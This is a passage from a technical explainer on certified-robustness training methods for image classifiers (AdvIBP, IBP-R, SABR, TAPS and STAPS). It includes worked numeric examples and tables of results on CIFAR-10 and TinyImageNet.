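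Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of the adversarial and IBP losses are (1, 0) and (−6, 8). Gradient descent on the summed loss steps against (−5, 8), which lowers the IBP loss but raises the adversarial loss. When the gradients conflict like this, AdvIBP removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other. Removing that part from the IBP gradient leaves (0, 8), and a small step against (0, 8) lowers the IBP loss with almost no effect on the adversarial loss. When the gradients do not conflict, AdvIBP steps against the direction halfway between them, so the longer gradient does not dominate.

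This rule gives a biased direction when training estimates both gradients from small batches of images. The combined direction is not a linear function of the gradients, so its average over many batches differs from the direction that the full training set would give. Fan and Li designed their update to remove this bias and analysed its convergence.

AdvIBP certified 33.43% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, 1.4 points more than Gowal and colleagues had achieved with IBP. That is a small gain for a method that needs a special optimiser, and Shi and colleagues soon raised plain IBP to 34.4% with better initialisation and regularisation. De Palma and colleagues later tuned the simpler weighted sum, which had served as a baseline for AdvIBP, into MTL-IBP.

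### IBP-R: a wider attack and a penalty

De Palma and colleagues introduced IBP-R in 2022. It keeps COLT's penalty on unstable units but trains all the layers at once. Its two main components are both meant to make the trained network easier to verify with branch and bound.

One technique is to attack over a larger box than the one to be certified. For a target radius of 2/255, the attack may change each coordinate by up to 4.2/255, and for 8/255, by up to 13.6/255. A network that withstands the wider attack should be robust by some margin within the smaller box, so a verifier can succeed there with less precise bounds.

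The other is the penalty. On a graph of a ReLU's output against its input, the function over an interval from l to u is a bent line if the unit is unstable. The smallest convex region containing that line is a triangle of area ½·(−l)·u, and branch-and-bound verifiers commonly use this triangle to bound the network. IBP-R adds up the areas for all layers, using IBP to compute l and u over the enlarged box:

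loss = (adversarial loss over the enlarged box) + ρ · Σ ½·(−l)·u + (penalty on absolute weights).

In the two-input example, each first-layer unit has l = −2 and u = 2, so its triangle has area 2. If an offset shifted the interval to [−3.5, 0.5], the area would fall to 0.875, and if the interval no longer crossed zero, the area would be 0. The area is more sensitive to the end nearer zero. Lowering u from 0.5 reduces the area at a rate of 1.75, while raising l from −3.5 reduces it at a rate of only 0.25. Gradient descent therefore tends to push a unit with a lopsided interval fully on or fully off. IBP's formulas are differentiable throughout, so this gradient reaches every earlier layer, unlike COLT's.

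De Palma and colleagues also tried dropping the penalty for training images on which the attack succeeds, since tighter bounds don't help where the network is not robust. At 8/255, this raised natural accuracy from 51.43% to 52.74% but lowered certified accuracy from 27.87% to 27.55%. At 2/255, it made no clear difference.

IBP-R trained in 2.6 hours at 2/255, less than a third of the time the JAX version of COLT needed, and reached similar accuracy. De Palma and colleagues tuned its settings on the test images, as was common at the time, so its reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

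### Small and large radii

De Palma and colleagues retrained COLT and certified it with the same verifier as IBP-R. The certified accuracies were a little higher than Balunović and Vechev had reported, probably because the verifier was better. The IBP figures come from Shi and colleagues, who used a network with 17.2 million parameters, about eight times as many as the COLT and IBP-R networks.

| Radius | Training | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
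|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% | – | 52.85% |
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.28% | – | 34.42% |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% |

At 2/255, COLT and IBP-R beat IBP by about nine points in certified accuracy and over 11 points in natural accuracy, despite their much smaller networks. At 8/255, IBP leads by about six points in certified accuracy, but the two attack-based methods still lead by more than three points in natural accuracy.

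At 8/255, IBP certified 34.42% of the images. Even a perfect verifier could not have certified that many for the IBP-R network, because attacks broke it on all but 31.89%. Part of the difference is probably due to network size. De Palma and colleagues expected IBP-R to become more competitive on larger networks, and the four-layer network that Mao, Müller and colleagues trained with IBP certified only 31.0% at this radius. That is still three points above IBP-R's result, but a perfect verifier might have certified that many images for IBP-R.

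## How does SABR train on a small box around an attack?

COLT and IBP-R certified far more images than IBP at 2/255 but fell well behind it at 8/255. SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, did well at both radii. It keeps the IBP loss but computes it on a much smaller box around an attack point. The bounds are still interval bounds, so they remain easy to optimise, and they are tighter because IBP's error grows quickly with the size of the box.

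### The training step

For each training image, SABR takes five steps:

1. Run PGD in the full box of radius ε to find an input x* with a high loss.
2. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε, where λ, the subselection ratio, lies between 0 and 1.
3. Move x* just far enough inwards that every coordinate is at least τ from the edge of the full box. The result, x′, is the centre of the small box.
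4. Propagate the small box through the network with IBP, which gives an upper bound on each logit difference.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on these bounds and update the weights to reduce it.

Suppose one colour value of an image is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the perturbation radius is 2/255 and λ is 0.1. The attacker may choose any value from 98 to 102, and PGD gives 102. The small box has a radius of 0.2, so step 3 moves its centre to 101.8, and the box covers values from 101.6 to 102. If the colour value is 0, it can only rise, so the permitted range is half as wide, and the algorithm halves the radius of the small box in that coordinate too.

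This box covers a tenth of the permitted range in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, so it would take 10^3072 boxes to fill the region. Müller and colleagues point out that earlier work on other threat models, such as rotations or stickers placed on an image, could cover every permitted change with a manageable number of subsets. When every pixel can change independently, the number of subsets needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. SABR therefore relies on the attack to choose one important box to train on.

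In the original experiments, PGD takes eight steps. The first four have size 0.5ε, together enough to cross the full box, the next three are ten times smaller, and the last is a hundred times smaller. Training starts with one epoch on unchanged images, then ε rises to its target over 80 epochs on CIFAR-10. Because λ stays constant, the small box grows in proportion to ε. SABR takes its initialisation and warmup penalties from Shi and colleagues, but computes the penalties on the small boxes.

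The attack accounts for most of the extra computation. According to Mao and colleagues, a SABR update with M attack steps takes as long as M + 2 ordinary updates. With eight steps, that is five times as long as an IBP update. Müller and colleagues needed about seven hours on one graphics card to train a CIFAR-10 network.

### Between adversarial training and IBP

In the two-input example from the first section, the full box runs from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and the true maximum of the logit difference d is −3, at (1, 1). Suppose PGD finds that point and λ is 0.25. The centre moves to (0.75, 0.75), and the small box runs from 0.5 to 1 in both coordinates. IBP then gives:

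- x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 2, so h1 does too.
- x1 − x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.5.
- h1 + h2 − 2 is at most 0.5, and h1 − h2 is at most 2.
- d is at most 2 · 0.5 + 2 − 5 = −2.

SABR's bound of d = −2 is 1 above the true maximum, whereas the IBP bound on the full box is 4 above it. SABR's bound is also negative, so the robust image no longer gets the loss of a misclassified one. The slope of the cross-entropy at d = −2 is 0.12, so the image influences the next update about 2.5 times as much as it would under its true worst-case loss, compared with about 15 times as much under IBP on the full box.

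For any λ, the centre is (1 − λ, 1 − λ), the upper bounds on h1 and h2 are 2 and 2λ, and the bound on d is 4λ − 3:

| λ | Range of x1 and x2 | Bound on d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | −2 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.313 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1.313 |

At λ = 0, the box is the attack point and SABR is adversarial training. At λ = 1, step 3 moves the centre back to the original image, whatever the attack found, and SABR is IBP training. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for any network, the loss rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as λ increases from 0 to 1.

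The loss always lies between these two ends. Step 3 moves each coordinate by at most τ, so the attack point stays inside the small box, and IBP's bound for that box cannot be lower than the logit difference at the attack point. Nor can it be higher than the bound for the full box, which contains the small one. Hence

adversarial loss ≤ SABR loss ≤ IBP loss.

Training on a very small box still differs from training on a single point. If the box is so small that every ReLU stays either on or off throughout it, IBP's centre is exactly the network's output at x′, and its radius is τ times the summed absolute weights of all active paths. SABR then amounts to adversarial training with a penalty on those sums. The penalty can be large because CNN7's layers enlarge a box so much. In the SABR-trained network that Müller and colleagues measured at 2/255, the average row sums of the seven layers multiply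 to about 166,000, ignoring any shrinking by the ReLUs, compared with about 350 million in the PGD-trained network.

For the SABR network with λ = 0.05, the gradient of the training loss had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the gradient of the cross-entropy on attacked images, compared with 0.80 for IBP. SABR at this setting therefore moves the weights in nearly the same direction as adversarial training.

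### When the bound is too low

If PGD finds the worst input, the small box contains it, so the SABR loss is at least the worst-case loss. If PGD misses that input, the SABR loss can be lower than the worst-case loss.

In the example, an attack that starts where x2 is negative always misses the worst input. There h1 is never larger than h2, so d is −5 and its gradient is zero. If PGD starts at (0, −0.5), it stays there. With λ = 0.25, the small box around that point covers x1 from −0.25 to 0.25 and x2 from −0.75 to −0.25. In this box, x1 + x2 is never positive, so h1 is 0, and h2 is at most 1. Both ReLUs in the formula for d are therefore zero, and SABR's bound is −5. This bound is correct for the small box but below the true maximum of −3, because the worst input lies outside the box. The loss is 0.007, about a seventh of the worst-case loss.

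A large enough box can make up for the failed attack. From the same starting point, the bound is −4.5 at λ = 0.5 and reaches −3 at about λ = 0.64. Even then, the box does not contain (1, 1), and the bound reaches −3 only because IBP overestimates the maximum within the box. The looseness that harms IBP training can therefore partly compensate for a weak attack.

PGD starts from a new random point in each epoch, so missing an attack in one epoch is less of a problem. Kaulen and colleagues rely on this when they allow only one start per image, and they expect the variation between epochs to approximate the worst case well overall.

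Müller and colleagues checked how often SABR's bounds are too low, using a network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer, which is small enough for an exact solver. They trained it on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1 with λ = 0.1, and compared the bounds for 100 test images with the exact worst logit difference. Many of SABR's bounds were too low, but on average they were closer to the exact value than IBP's bounds or the results of a much stronger PGD attack with 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class.

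### Choosing where the box goes

To find out how much the attack contributes, Müller and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 with the small box in different places. They used λ = 0.05 for every box and measured accuracy on the first 1,000 test images.

| Variant | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
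| Box at a random position | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Single-step attack (FGSM) | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Box allowed to stick out of the region | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of IBP | 80.3% | 56.7% |

Using small boxes without an attack cut certified accuracy by more than half, although it raised natural accuracy by two to four points. A single attack step recovered most of the loss, and the remaining seven steps added 2.8 points. Omitting step 3, which lets the small box extend beyond the permitted region, raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points, but on 1,000 images that difference could easily be due to chance.

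The size of the effect is surprising, because moving the box changes the loss of an already trained network only slightly. When Müller and colleagues computed the IBP loss of trained networks on boxes around attack points and around the original images, the loss was somewhat higher around the attack points, but the training method affected it much more. The position probably matters mainly during training, because if the boxes are always around the original image, nothing in the loss penalizes the network for changing its prediction near the edge of the region.

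The last row of the table tests the other component, the bounds. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and the generally tighter CROWN relaxation for the output. Using it lowered certified accuracy by 4.3 points, so the paradox that training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks also appears on small boxes.

### Shrinking the ReLU outputs

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original SABR includes one more change, which further weakens the bounds' influence. For an unstable ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, IBP normally returns the interval from 0 to u. SABR returns the interval from 0 to 0.8·u, which multiplies both the centre and the radius by 0.8. ReLUs that are on or off throughout the small box keep their usual bounds. Few units are unstable in a SABR-trained network, but the reductions compound, so a contribution that passes through an unstable unit in each of CNN7's six ReLU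 layers shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

In the example with the attack at (1, 1) and λ = 0.25, the upper bound on h2 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The bound on h1 + h2 − 2 falls to 0.4 too, and the ReLU after it is also unstable, so its output is at most 0.32. The bound on d becomes 2 · 0.32 + 2 − 5 = −2.36 instead of −2.

Shrinking removes the guarantee that the SABR loss is at least the adversarial loss. At λ = 0.51, the box is just large enough to make h1 unstable. Its upper bound drops from 2 to 1.6, and the bound on d is −3.05, which is lower than the −3 found by the attack. At λ = 0.49, h1 is still on throughout the box and the bound is −2.15, so a slightly larger box gives a much lower bound. The same jump can occur when a weight update makes a unit unstable. Shrinking also means that λ = 1 no longer recovers IBP, since the bound there is −1.8 instead of +1.

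Müller and colleagues did not test the effect of shrinking separately. They did not use it in their other experiments at this radius, including the one that produced the SABR network in the table above, which reached 80.4% natural and 61.0% certified accuracy. Shrinking is therefore unlikely to explain most of SABR's advantage over IBP.

### The original results

Müller and colleagues trained CNN7 networks and certified them with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. They compared their results with the best published figures for each earlier method, regardless of the network used. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

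| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 25.92% / 17.87% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 46.29% / 33.38% | 25.62% / 17.93% |
| COLT | 78.4% / 60.5% | 51.7% / 27.5% | – |
| IBP-R | 78.19% / 61.97% | 51.43% / 27.87% | – |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.85% / 20.46% |

SABR had the highest natural and certified accuracy in all three columns. It also led on handwritten digits, where the differences were smaller. At ε = 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.40%, compared with 93.10% for IBP. Later tuning has raised all the SABR figures in the table, with the largest gains on TinyImageNet.

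The size of the advantage depends on the radius. At 2/255, SABR beat IBP by ten points in certified accuracy and twelve in natural accuracy, but it beat IBP-R, which used a much smaller network, by only about one point in each. De Palma and colleagues quote later results for both methods on the same network, twice as wide as CNN7. There, SABR had slightly higher certified accuracy (63.28% against 62.03%), and IBP-R had slightly higher natural accuracy (80.46% against 79.89%).

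At 8/255, the certified accuracies of SABR and IBP differed by 0.16 points, but they were measured with different verifiers, and the published IBP figure came from IBP's own bounds. When Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on the published IBP network, it certified 35.30% of the images, slightly more than for SABR. The difference is also smaller than the chance variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.62 points in certified accuracy when Mao and colleagues later trained SABR with three random seeds at this radius. SABR's gain at 8/255 was therefore in natural accuracy, where it led IBP by more than three points.

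The stronger verifier made less difference to the comparison at 2/255. It raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP from 54.0% to 58.2%, but that network classified only 59.6% of the images correctly under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised its certified accuracy to SABR's.

SortNet, an architecture whose design limits how much the output can change, did better than SABR at 8/255, reaching 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy. SABR was well ahead of SortNet at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

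### Tuning λ and the attack

A larger ratio λ usually makes a network easier to certify but less accurate on unchanged images. Müller and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 0.7 at ε = 8/255. For handwritten digits, they used 0.4 at ε = 0.1 and 0.6 at ε = 0.3. On both datasets, the larger radius needs a larger λ because branch-and-bound is less effective at that radius.

Mao and colleagues tuned λ by comparing adversarial with certified accuracy. Where the gap was large, they raised λ by 0.1 at a time until the results stopped improving consistently. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, they raised it from 0.6 to 0.8. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they kept λ = 0.1 but trained at a radius of 3/255 and gave the loss on unchanged images a weight of 0.3.

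Kaulen and colleagues searched over λ and the other settings together, and estimated each setting's importance as the share of the variation in predicted accuracy it explains. The subselection ratio was highly important for both natural and certified accuracy on every benchmark. The number of attack steps, the attack radius and the training radius, which they allowed to be up to twice the target radius, also ranked high.

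They publish three of the best settings for each benchmark: the one with the highest natural accuracy, the one with the highest certified accuracy, and one in between. The two radius columns give the factors by which the search enlarged the attack and training radii.

| Benchmark | Setting | λ | Attack radius | Attack steps | Training radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Highest natural | 0.012 | 2.64 | 6 | 1.14 |
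| | In between | 0.012 | 2.85 | 4 | 1.55 |
| | Highest certified | 0.029 | 2.93 | 4 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest natural | 0.305 | 2.71 | 1 | 1.46 |
| | In between | 0.336 | 2.74 | 1 | 1.48 |
| | Highest certified | 0.5 | 1.35 | 5 | 1.00 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Highest natural | 0.001 | 1.78 | 2 | 1.46 |
| | In between | 0.001 | 2.29 | 5 | 1.27 |
| | Highest certified | 0.002 | 2.72 | 8 | 1.78 |

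On each benchmark, λ is largest in the setting with the highest certified accuracy. At the two smaller radii, λ is far below the values of 0.1 and 0.4 that Müller and colleagues chose. On TinyImageNet, the small box is almost a point, and SABR is close to adversarial training with a penalty on the weights along active paths.

But λ alone does not determine the balance. The first two settings at 2/255 have the same λ to three decimal places, but their certified accuracies are 60.03% and 64.11%, while their natural accuracies differ by only about one point. The second setting has a larger training radius but also a much lower learning rate, so the radius may not account for the whole difference.

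The number of attack steps has a less regular effect. At 8/255, the two settings with higher natural accuracy use a single step, and the one with the highest certified accuracy uses five. This agrees with the earlier experiment on box position, where a single-step attack raised natural accuracy slightly and lowered certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the number of steps also rises with certified accuracy, from two to eight, but at 2/255 it falls from six to four.

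The search does not include ReLU shrinking as a setting, but the wide attack radii partly substitute for it. Kaulen and colleagues say the two have a similar effect because both put more emphasis on the adversarial part of a mixed loss.

The search only allowed λ between 0.001 and 0.5, which excluded the original value of 0.7 for 8/255. The setting with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is at the upper limit, and two of the TinyImageNet settings are at the lower limit. A wider range might have produced better networks at either end.

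The importance scores for certified accuracy also need some caution, because the search that produced them used incomplete verifiers. A larger λ tightens IBP bounds directly, so it may affect certified accuracy more under those verifiers than under branch-and-bound. Among the best SABR settings, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under incomplete verifiers and under branch-and-bound was 0.84 at 8/255, but 0.67 at 2/255 and only 0.39 on TinyImageNet, where it was calculated from seven networks.

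## How do TAPS and STAPS divide a network between bounds and attacks?

SABR shrinks the input box, but IBP still propagates it through every layer, and the error grows with depth. TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks) keeps the full box but uses IBP only for the early layers and an adversarial attack for the later ones. Mao and colleagues introduced TAPS in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, along with STAPS, which applies the same split to SABR's small box.

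### Bounds first, then an attack

TAPS cuts the network into a feature extractor, which contains the early layers, and a classifier, which contains the rest. For each training image, it takes four steps:

1. Propagate the full box of radius ε through the feature extractor with IBP. This gives a range from l to u for each of the extractor's outputs, and together these ranges form the latent box.
2. For each wrong class, run PGD inside the latent box to find a point where the logit difference for that class is high.
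3. Compute the cross-entropy on these logit differences. This is the TAPS loss.
4. Multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss of the whole network, and update the weights of both parts.

The latent box contains every output the extractor can produce for a permitted input, but also points that no input produces. Those extra points tend to raise the TAPS loss above the worst-case loss. PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the loss. The two errors partly cancel, but either can be larger. The TAPS loss can never exceed the IBP loss, because IBP's bounds hold for every point in the box.

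In the two-input example from the first section, a split after the first ReLU layer makes h1 and h2 the extractor's outputs. Each ranges from 0 to 2, so the latent box is a square. The classifier computes

d = 2·ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) + ReLU(h1 − h2) − 5.

The highest value in the square is −1, at h1 = h2 = 2. IBP's bound is +1 because it adds the largest value of the first ReLU, which requires h1 = h2 = 2, to the largest value of the second, which requires h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. An attack evaluates the classifier at one point at a time, so it cannot combine values from different points. It is still affected by the extractor's error, because no input gives h1 = h2 = 2. The true maximum is −3.

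PGD does not always find the highest point in the square. Half of the possible starting points lead to (2, 2), where d = −1. A quarter lead to (2, 0), where d = −3, which equals the true maximum. In the remaining quarter the gradient is zero, so PGD stays where it started, with d = −5. The average d over random starts is −2.5, which is closer to the true maximum than a perfect latent attack would be.

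The position of the split controls how much of the network IBP covers. If the classifier is empty, TAPS is plain IBP training. A larger classifier leaves fewer layers in which IBP's error can build up. The split can only move one layer at a time, whereas SABR's λ can take any value between 0 and 1.

### One attack per class

Ordinary adversarial training runs one attack per image to find the point with the highest cross-entropy. Even a perfect attack of this kind can miss a misclassified point. Suppose there are two wrong classes, and the logit differences (wrong class minus true class) at three points in the latent box are (−0.1, −0.1), (0.2, −3) and (−3, 0.2). The network misclassifies the last two points, where one difference is positive. But the cross-entropy is 1.03 at the first point and only 0.82 at the others, so the attack returns the first point, which the network classifies correctly.

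TAPS instead runs a separate attack for each wrong class and combines the results. Here the highest logit difference is 0.2 for both wrong classes, which gives a loss of 1.24. If every attack finds the true maximum and all of these maxima are negative, the classifier is correct throughout the latent box, which proves that the network is robust.

Using a separate attack for each class also makes training more stable. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues found that training with a single attack collapsed every time if the classifier had only one ReLU layer, ending at 31.47% natural accuracy. With separate attacks, the same split reached 97.94% natural and 93.62% certified accuracy. The gain was much smaller for larger classifiers. Certified accuracy rose from 92.91% to 93.03% with three ReLU layers, and from 92.41% to 92.70% with six.

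### The gradient connector

Updating the classifier is straightforward, because the latent attack points are ordinary inputs to it. Updating the extractor is harder. IBP's formulas give the effect of each extractor weight on the bounds l and u, and backpropagation through the classifier gives the effect of an attack point ẑ on the loss. Neither gives the effect of l and u on ẑ, which the update also requires.

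Differentiating ẑ with respect to the bounds does not give a useful gradient. A small change to a bound rarely changes the direction of a PGD step, so apart from the random start, the bounds affect ẑ only when PGD clips a coordinate to the edge of the latent box. TAPS addresses this problem, which COLT left open, with an artificial gradient that Mao and colleagues call the gradient connector.

In principle, moving the lower bound of coordinate i could affect every coordinate of the attack point:

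dL/dl_i = Σ_j (dL/dẑ_j) · (∂ẑ_j/∂l_i).

In a single PGD step, though, the bounds of one coordinate influence neither the sign of the gradient nor the clipping in any other coordinate, because the box has sides parallel to the axes. Mao and colleagues therefore keep only the term with j = i:

dL/dl_i = (dL/dẑ_i) · (∂ẑ_i/∂l_i).

The same applies to the upper bound u_i. This is exact for a one-step attack, apart from the effect of the random start, and Mao and colleagues consider it a mild assumption for longer attacks. The connector then only has to supply the last factor for each bound.

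Let p = (ẑ − l)/(u − l) be the position of the attack point within its interval, so that p is 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper bound. Mao and colleagues considered three connectors:

| Connector | Factor for the lower bound | Factor for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if p = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Linear | 1 − p | p |
| Rectified linear | max(0, 1 − p/c) | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/c) |

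The binary connector follows from the clipping step. A coordinate that ends on a bound moves with that bound, and one that ends inside the interval does not move. Many coordinates end inside, so the extractor gets few gradients. The connector is also abrupt, because a bound that lies exactly on a local maximum of the loss gets the full gradient but would get none if the box were slightly larger.

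The linear connector always passes on some gradient, but part of it goes to the wrong bound. Suppose an interval runs from 0 to 2, the attack point ẑ is at 1.8, and the loss rises with ẑ. The upper bound gets 0.9 of the gradient and the lower bound gets 0.1, so training lowers both. Lowering the upper bound shrinks the latent box as intended, but lowering the lower bound widens it.

The rectified linear connector cuts off the influence of the distant bound. With c = 0.5, the factors in this case are 0.8 for the upper bound and 0 for the lower one. The constant c ranges from 0, which gives the binary connector, to 1, which gives the linear one. If c is below 0.5, neither bound gets a gradient in the middle of the interval. At c = 0.3, this gap covers 40% of the interval. If c is above 0.5, both bounds get a gradient in the middle, so only c = 0.5 avoids both problems.

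Experiments by Mao and colleagues supported this choice. TAPS accuracy, the share of images the classifier gets right at every latent attack point, was poor with the binary connector and highest at c = 0.5 among the values tested. If an interval has no width, both factors are 0.5, so the gradient passes through as if there had been no attack.

In the example, the attack point (2, 2) lies on both upper bounds, so the upper bounds have factors of 1 and the lower bounds have factors of 0. The input to the second ReLU is exactly zero at this point. If that ReLU counts as off, the slope of d is 2 in both coordinates. Training therefore lowers the upper bounds of h1 and h2, which it can do by reducing the absolute values of the first layer's weights.

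The connector changes only the backward pass. CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training, implements it as a custom gradient rule that returns its input unchanged in the forward pass. Because of the connector, the latent attacks train the extractor too, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) omits when it summarises TAPS as training the first part with IBP and the second with adversarial training.

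### Multiplying by the IBP loss

A network that resists every latent attack may still be too hard to verify, so TAPS keeps some pressure on the IBP bounds of the whole network:

loss = (TAPS loss) · (IBP loss).

Mao and colleagues interpret the product of the TAPS and IBP losses as a requirement that each image be certifiable with either the TAPS bounds or the IBP bounds, since the product is small when either loss is small. The TAPS loss never exceeds the IBP loss, so in practice the product mainly relaxes this requirement for images that appear robust under the TAPS bounds but not under the IBP bounds.

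By the product rule, the gradient of this loss is the TAPS gradient times the IBP loss plus the IBP gradient times the TAPS loss. Mao and colleagues reweight the two terms with a constant w:

2w/(1 + w) · (IBP loss) · ∇(TAPS loss) + 2/(1 + w) · (TAPS loss) · ∇(IBP loss).

At w = 1 this is the ordinary product rule. The default is w = 5, which CTRAIN also uses. The reweighted gradient has the same direction as the gradient of (TAPS loss)^w · (IBP loss), so the default amounts to raising the TAPS loss to the fifth power in that product. In the example, where the TAPS loss is 0.313 and the IBP loss is 1.313, the coefficient is 2.19 for the TAPS gradient and 0.10 for the IBP gradient.

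Mao and colleagues tested several weights on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, with one ReLU layer in the classifier:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.60% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
| w = 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% |
| w = 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% |
| w = 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% |
| w = 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
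| TAPS loss alone | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% |

The last two rows cover only part of the test set, because verification reached a two-day limit. Without the IBP loss, the network resists attacks slightly better than at w = 5, but the verifier can certify few images. The best weight depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy was highest at w = 10, but only 0.07 points higher than at w = 5.

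TAPS averages each of its two losses over a batch of images and then multiplies the averages, which reduces gradient noise. Mao and colleagues prove that, if the losses and their gradients are independent, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. Cross-entropy does not strictly satisfy this condition, since its slope rises with its value. Averaging also weakens the idea that each image needs only one kind of bound, because all images in a batch share the same two multipliers.

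During warmup, while ε rises to its target, the network trains on the IBP loss with the penalties of Shi and colleagues instead of the TAPS loss. On CIFAR-10, warmup takes 80 of the 160 epochs, so the latent attacks start from a network that already has fairly tight bounds.

TAPS accuracy also helps with model selection, which is generally difficult with unsound losses. Across all their CIFAR-10 networks, Mao and colleagues found that TAPS accuracy and certified accuracy had a correlation of 0.997 and differed by an average of 0.3 percentage points. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.914. They used TAPS accuracy to choose which version of a network to keep, without running the verifier on each one.

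### STAPS: starting from a small box

TAPS reduces regularisation only in the later layers. The extractor still has to propagate the full box, so its weights are regularised as strongly as in IBP training. In SABR, by contrast, boxes grow exponentially with depth whatever their initial size, so a single λ is a compromise between regularising the early layers too little and the later layers too much.

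STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. IBP propagates SABR's small box through the extractor, and a separate attack for each class then searches the resulting latent box. The SABR loss also replaces the IBP loss as the second factor of the product. Starting from a small box reduces box growth in the early layers, and the latent attack avoids further growth in the later ones.

Mao and colleagues checked this by comparing the bounds that IBP and PGD give when both start from the same latent box. A large difference means that training has done little to keep IBP's bounds tight in the later layers. The difference was much smaller for networks trained with SABR than with TAPS, and it was especially large for STAPS. SABR therefore regularises the later layers strongly, even though its boxes start small.

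In the example with λ = 0.25, SABR's small box gives a latent box from 1 to 2 for h1 and from 0 to 0.5 for h2. The highest logit difference in it is at (2, 0.5):

d = 2 · 0.5 + 1.5 − 5 = −2.5.

The table compares the methods on this network, assuming that every attack finds the highest point in its region.

| Method | Highest d | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | −3 | 0.049 |
| STAPS, λ = 0.25 | −2.5 | 0.079 |
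| SABR, λ = 0.25 | −2 | 0.127 |
| TAPS | −1 | 0.313 |
| IBP | +1 | 1.313 |

STAPS comes closest, but it can also be too low, because SABR's attack may put the small box in the wrong place or the latent attack may miss the worst point of the latent box.

### The original results

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 networks and certified them with MN-BaB, the verifier that Müller and colleagues had used for SABR. The table gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

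| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.85% / 20.46% |
| TAPS | 75.09% / 61.56% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 28.34% / 20.82% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 28.98% / 22.16% |

The clearest gain is on TinyImageNet, where STAPS's certified accuracy was 1.7 points higher than SABR's. At 2/255, it led by only 0.14 points, which is too small to mean much. When Mao and colleagues repeated the STAPS training three times, certified accuracy averaged 62.72%, slightly below the published SABR figure, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. At 8/255, STAPS had the highest natural accuracy of the three methods but the lowest certified accuracy.

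TAPS on its own did worse than SABR on CIFAR-10, with natural accuracy four points lower at 2/255 and more than two points lower at 8/255. Its published certified accuracy at 8/255 was also somewhat lucky, since three runs averaged only 34.57%. On handwritten digits, TAPS had higher certified accuracy than both SABR and STAPS at both radii tested there, beating SABR by about 0.2 points.

Mao and colleagues report that TAPS certified more images than COLT in every setting. At 2/255, TAPS certified 61.56% and COLT 60.5%. However, when De Palma and colleagues retrained COLT and certified the network with a better verifier, it was slightly ahead of TAPS in certified accuracy and more than three points ahead in natural accuracy. Joint training therefore gave TAPS no advantage at this radius, even with a much larger network. Mao and colleagues suggest that COLT's natural accuracy may be due to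 its zonotopes, which are more precise than boxes. At 8/255, TAPS's certified accuracy was more than six points higher than COLT's.

### Where to split the network

CNN7 has six ReLU layers, and Mao and colleagues trained one network for each possible number of ReLU layers in the classifier. A classifier with no ReLU layers corresponds to IBP training. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy under both MN-BaB and IBP.

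| ReLU layers in classifier | 2/255: natural | MN-BaB | IBP | 8/255: natural | MN-BaB | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 48.15% | 34.60% | 34.26% |
| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 49.76% | 35.10% | 32.92% |
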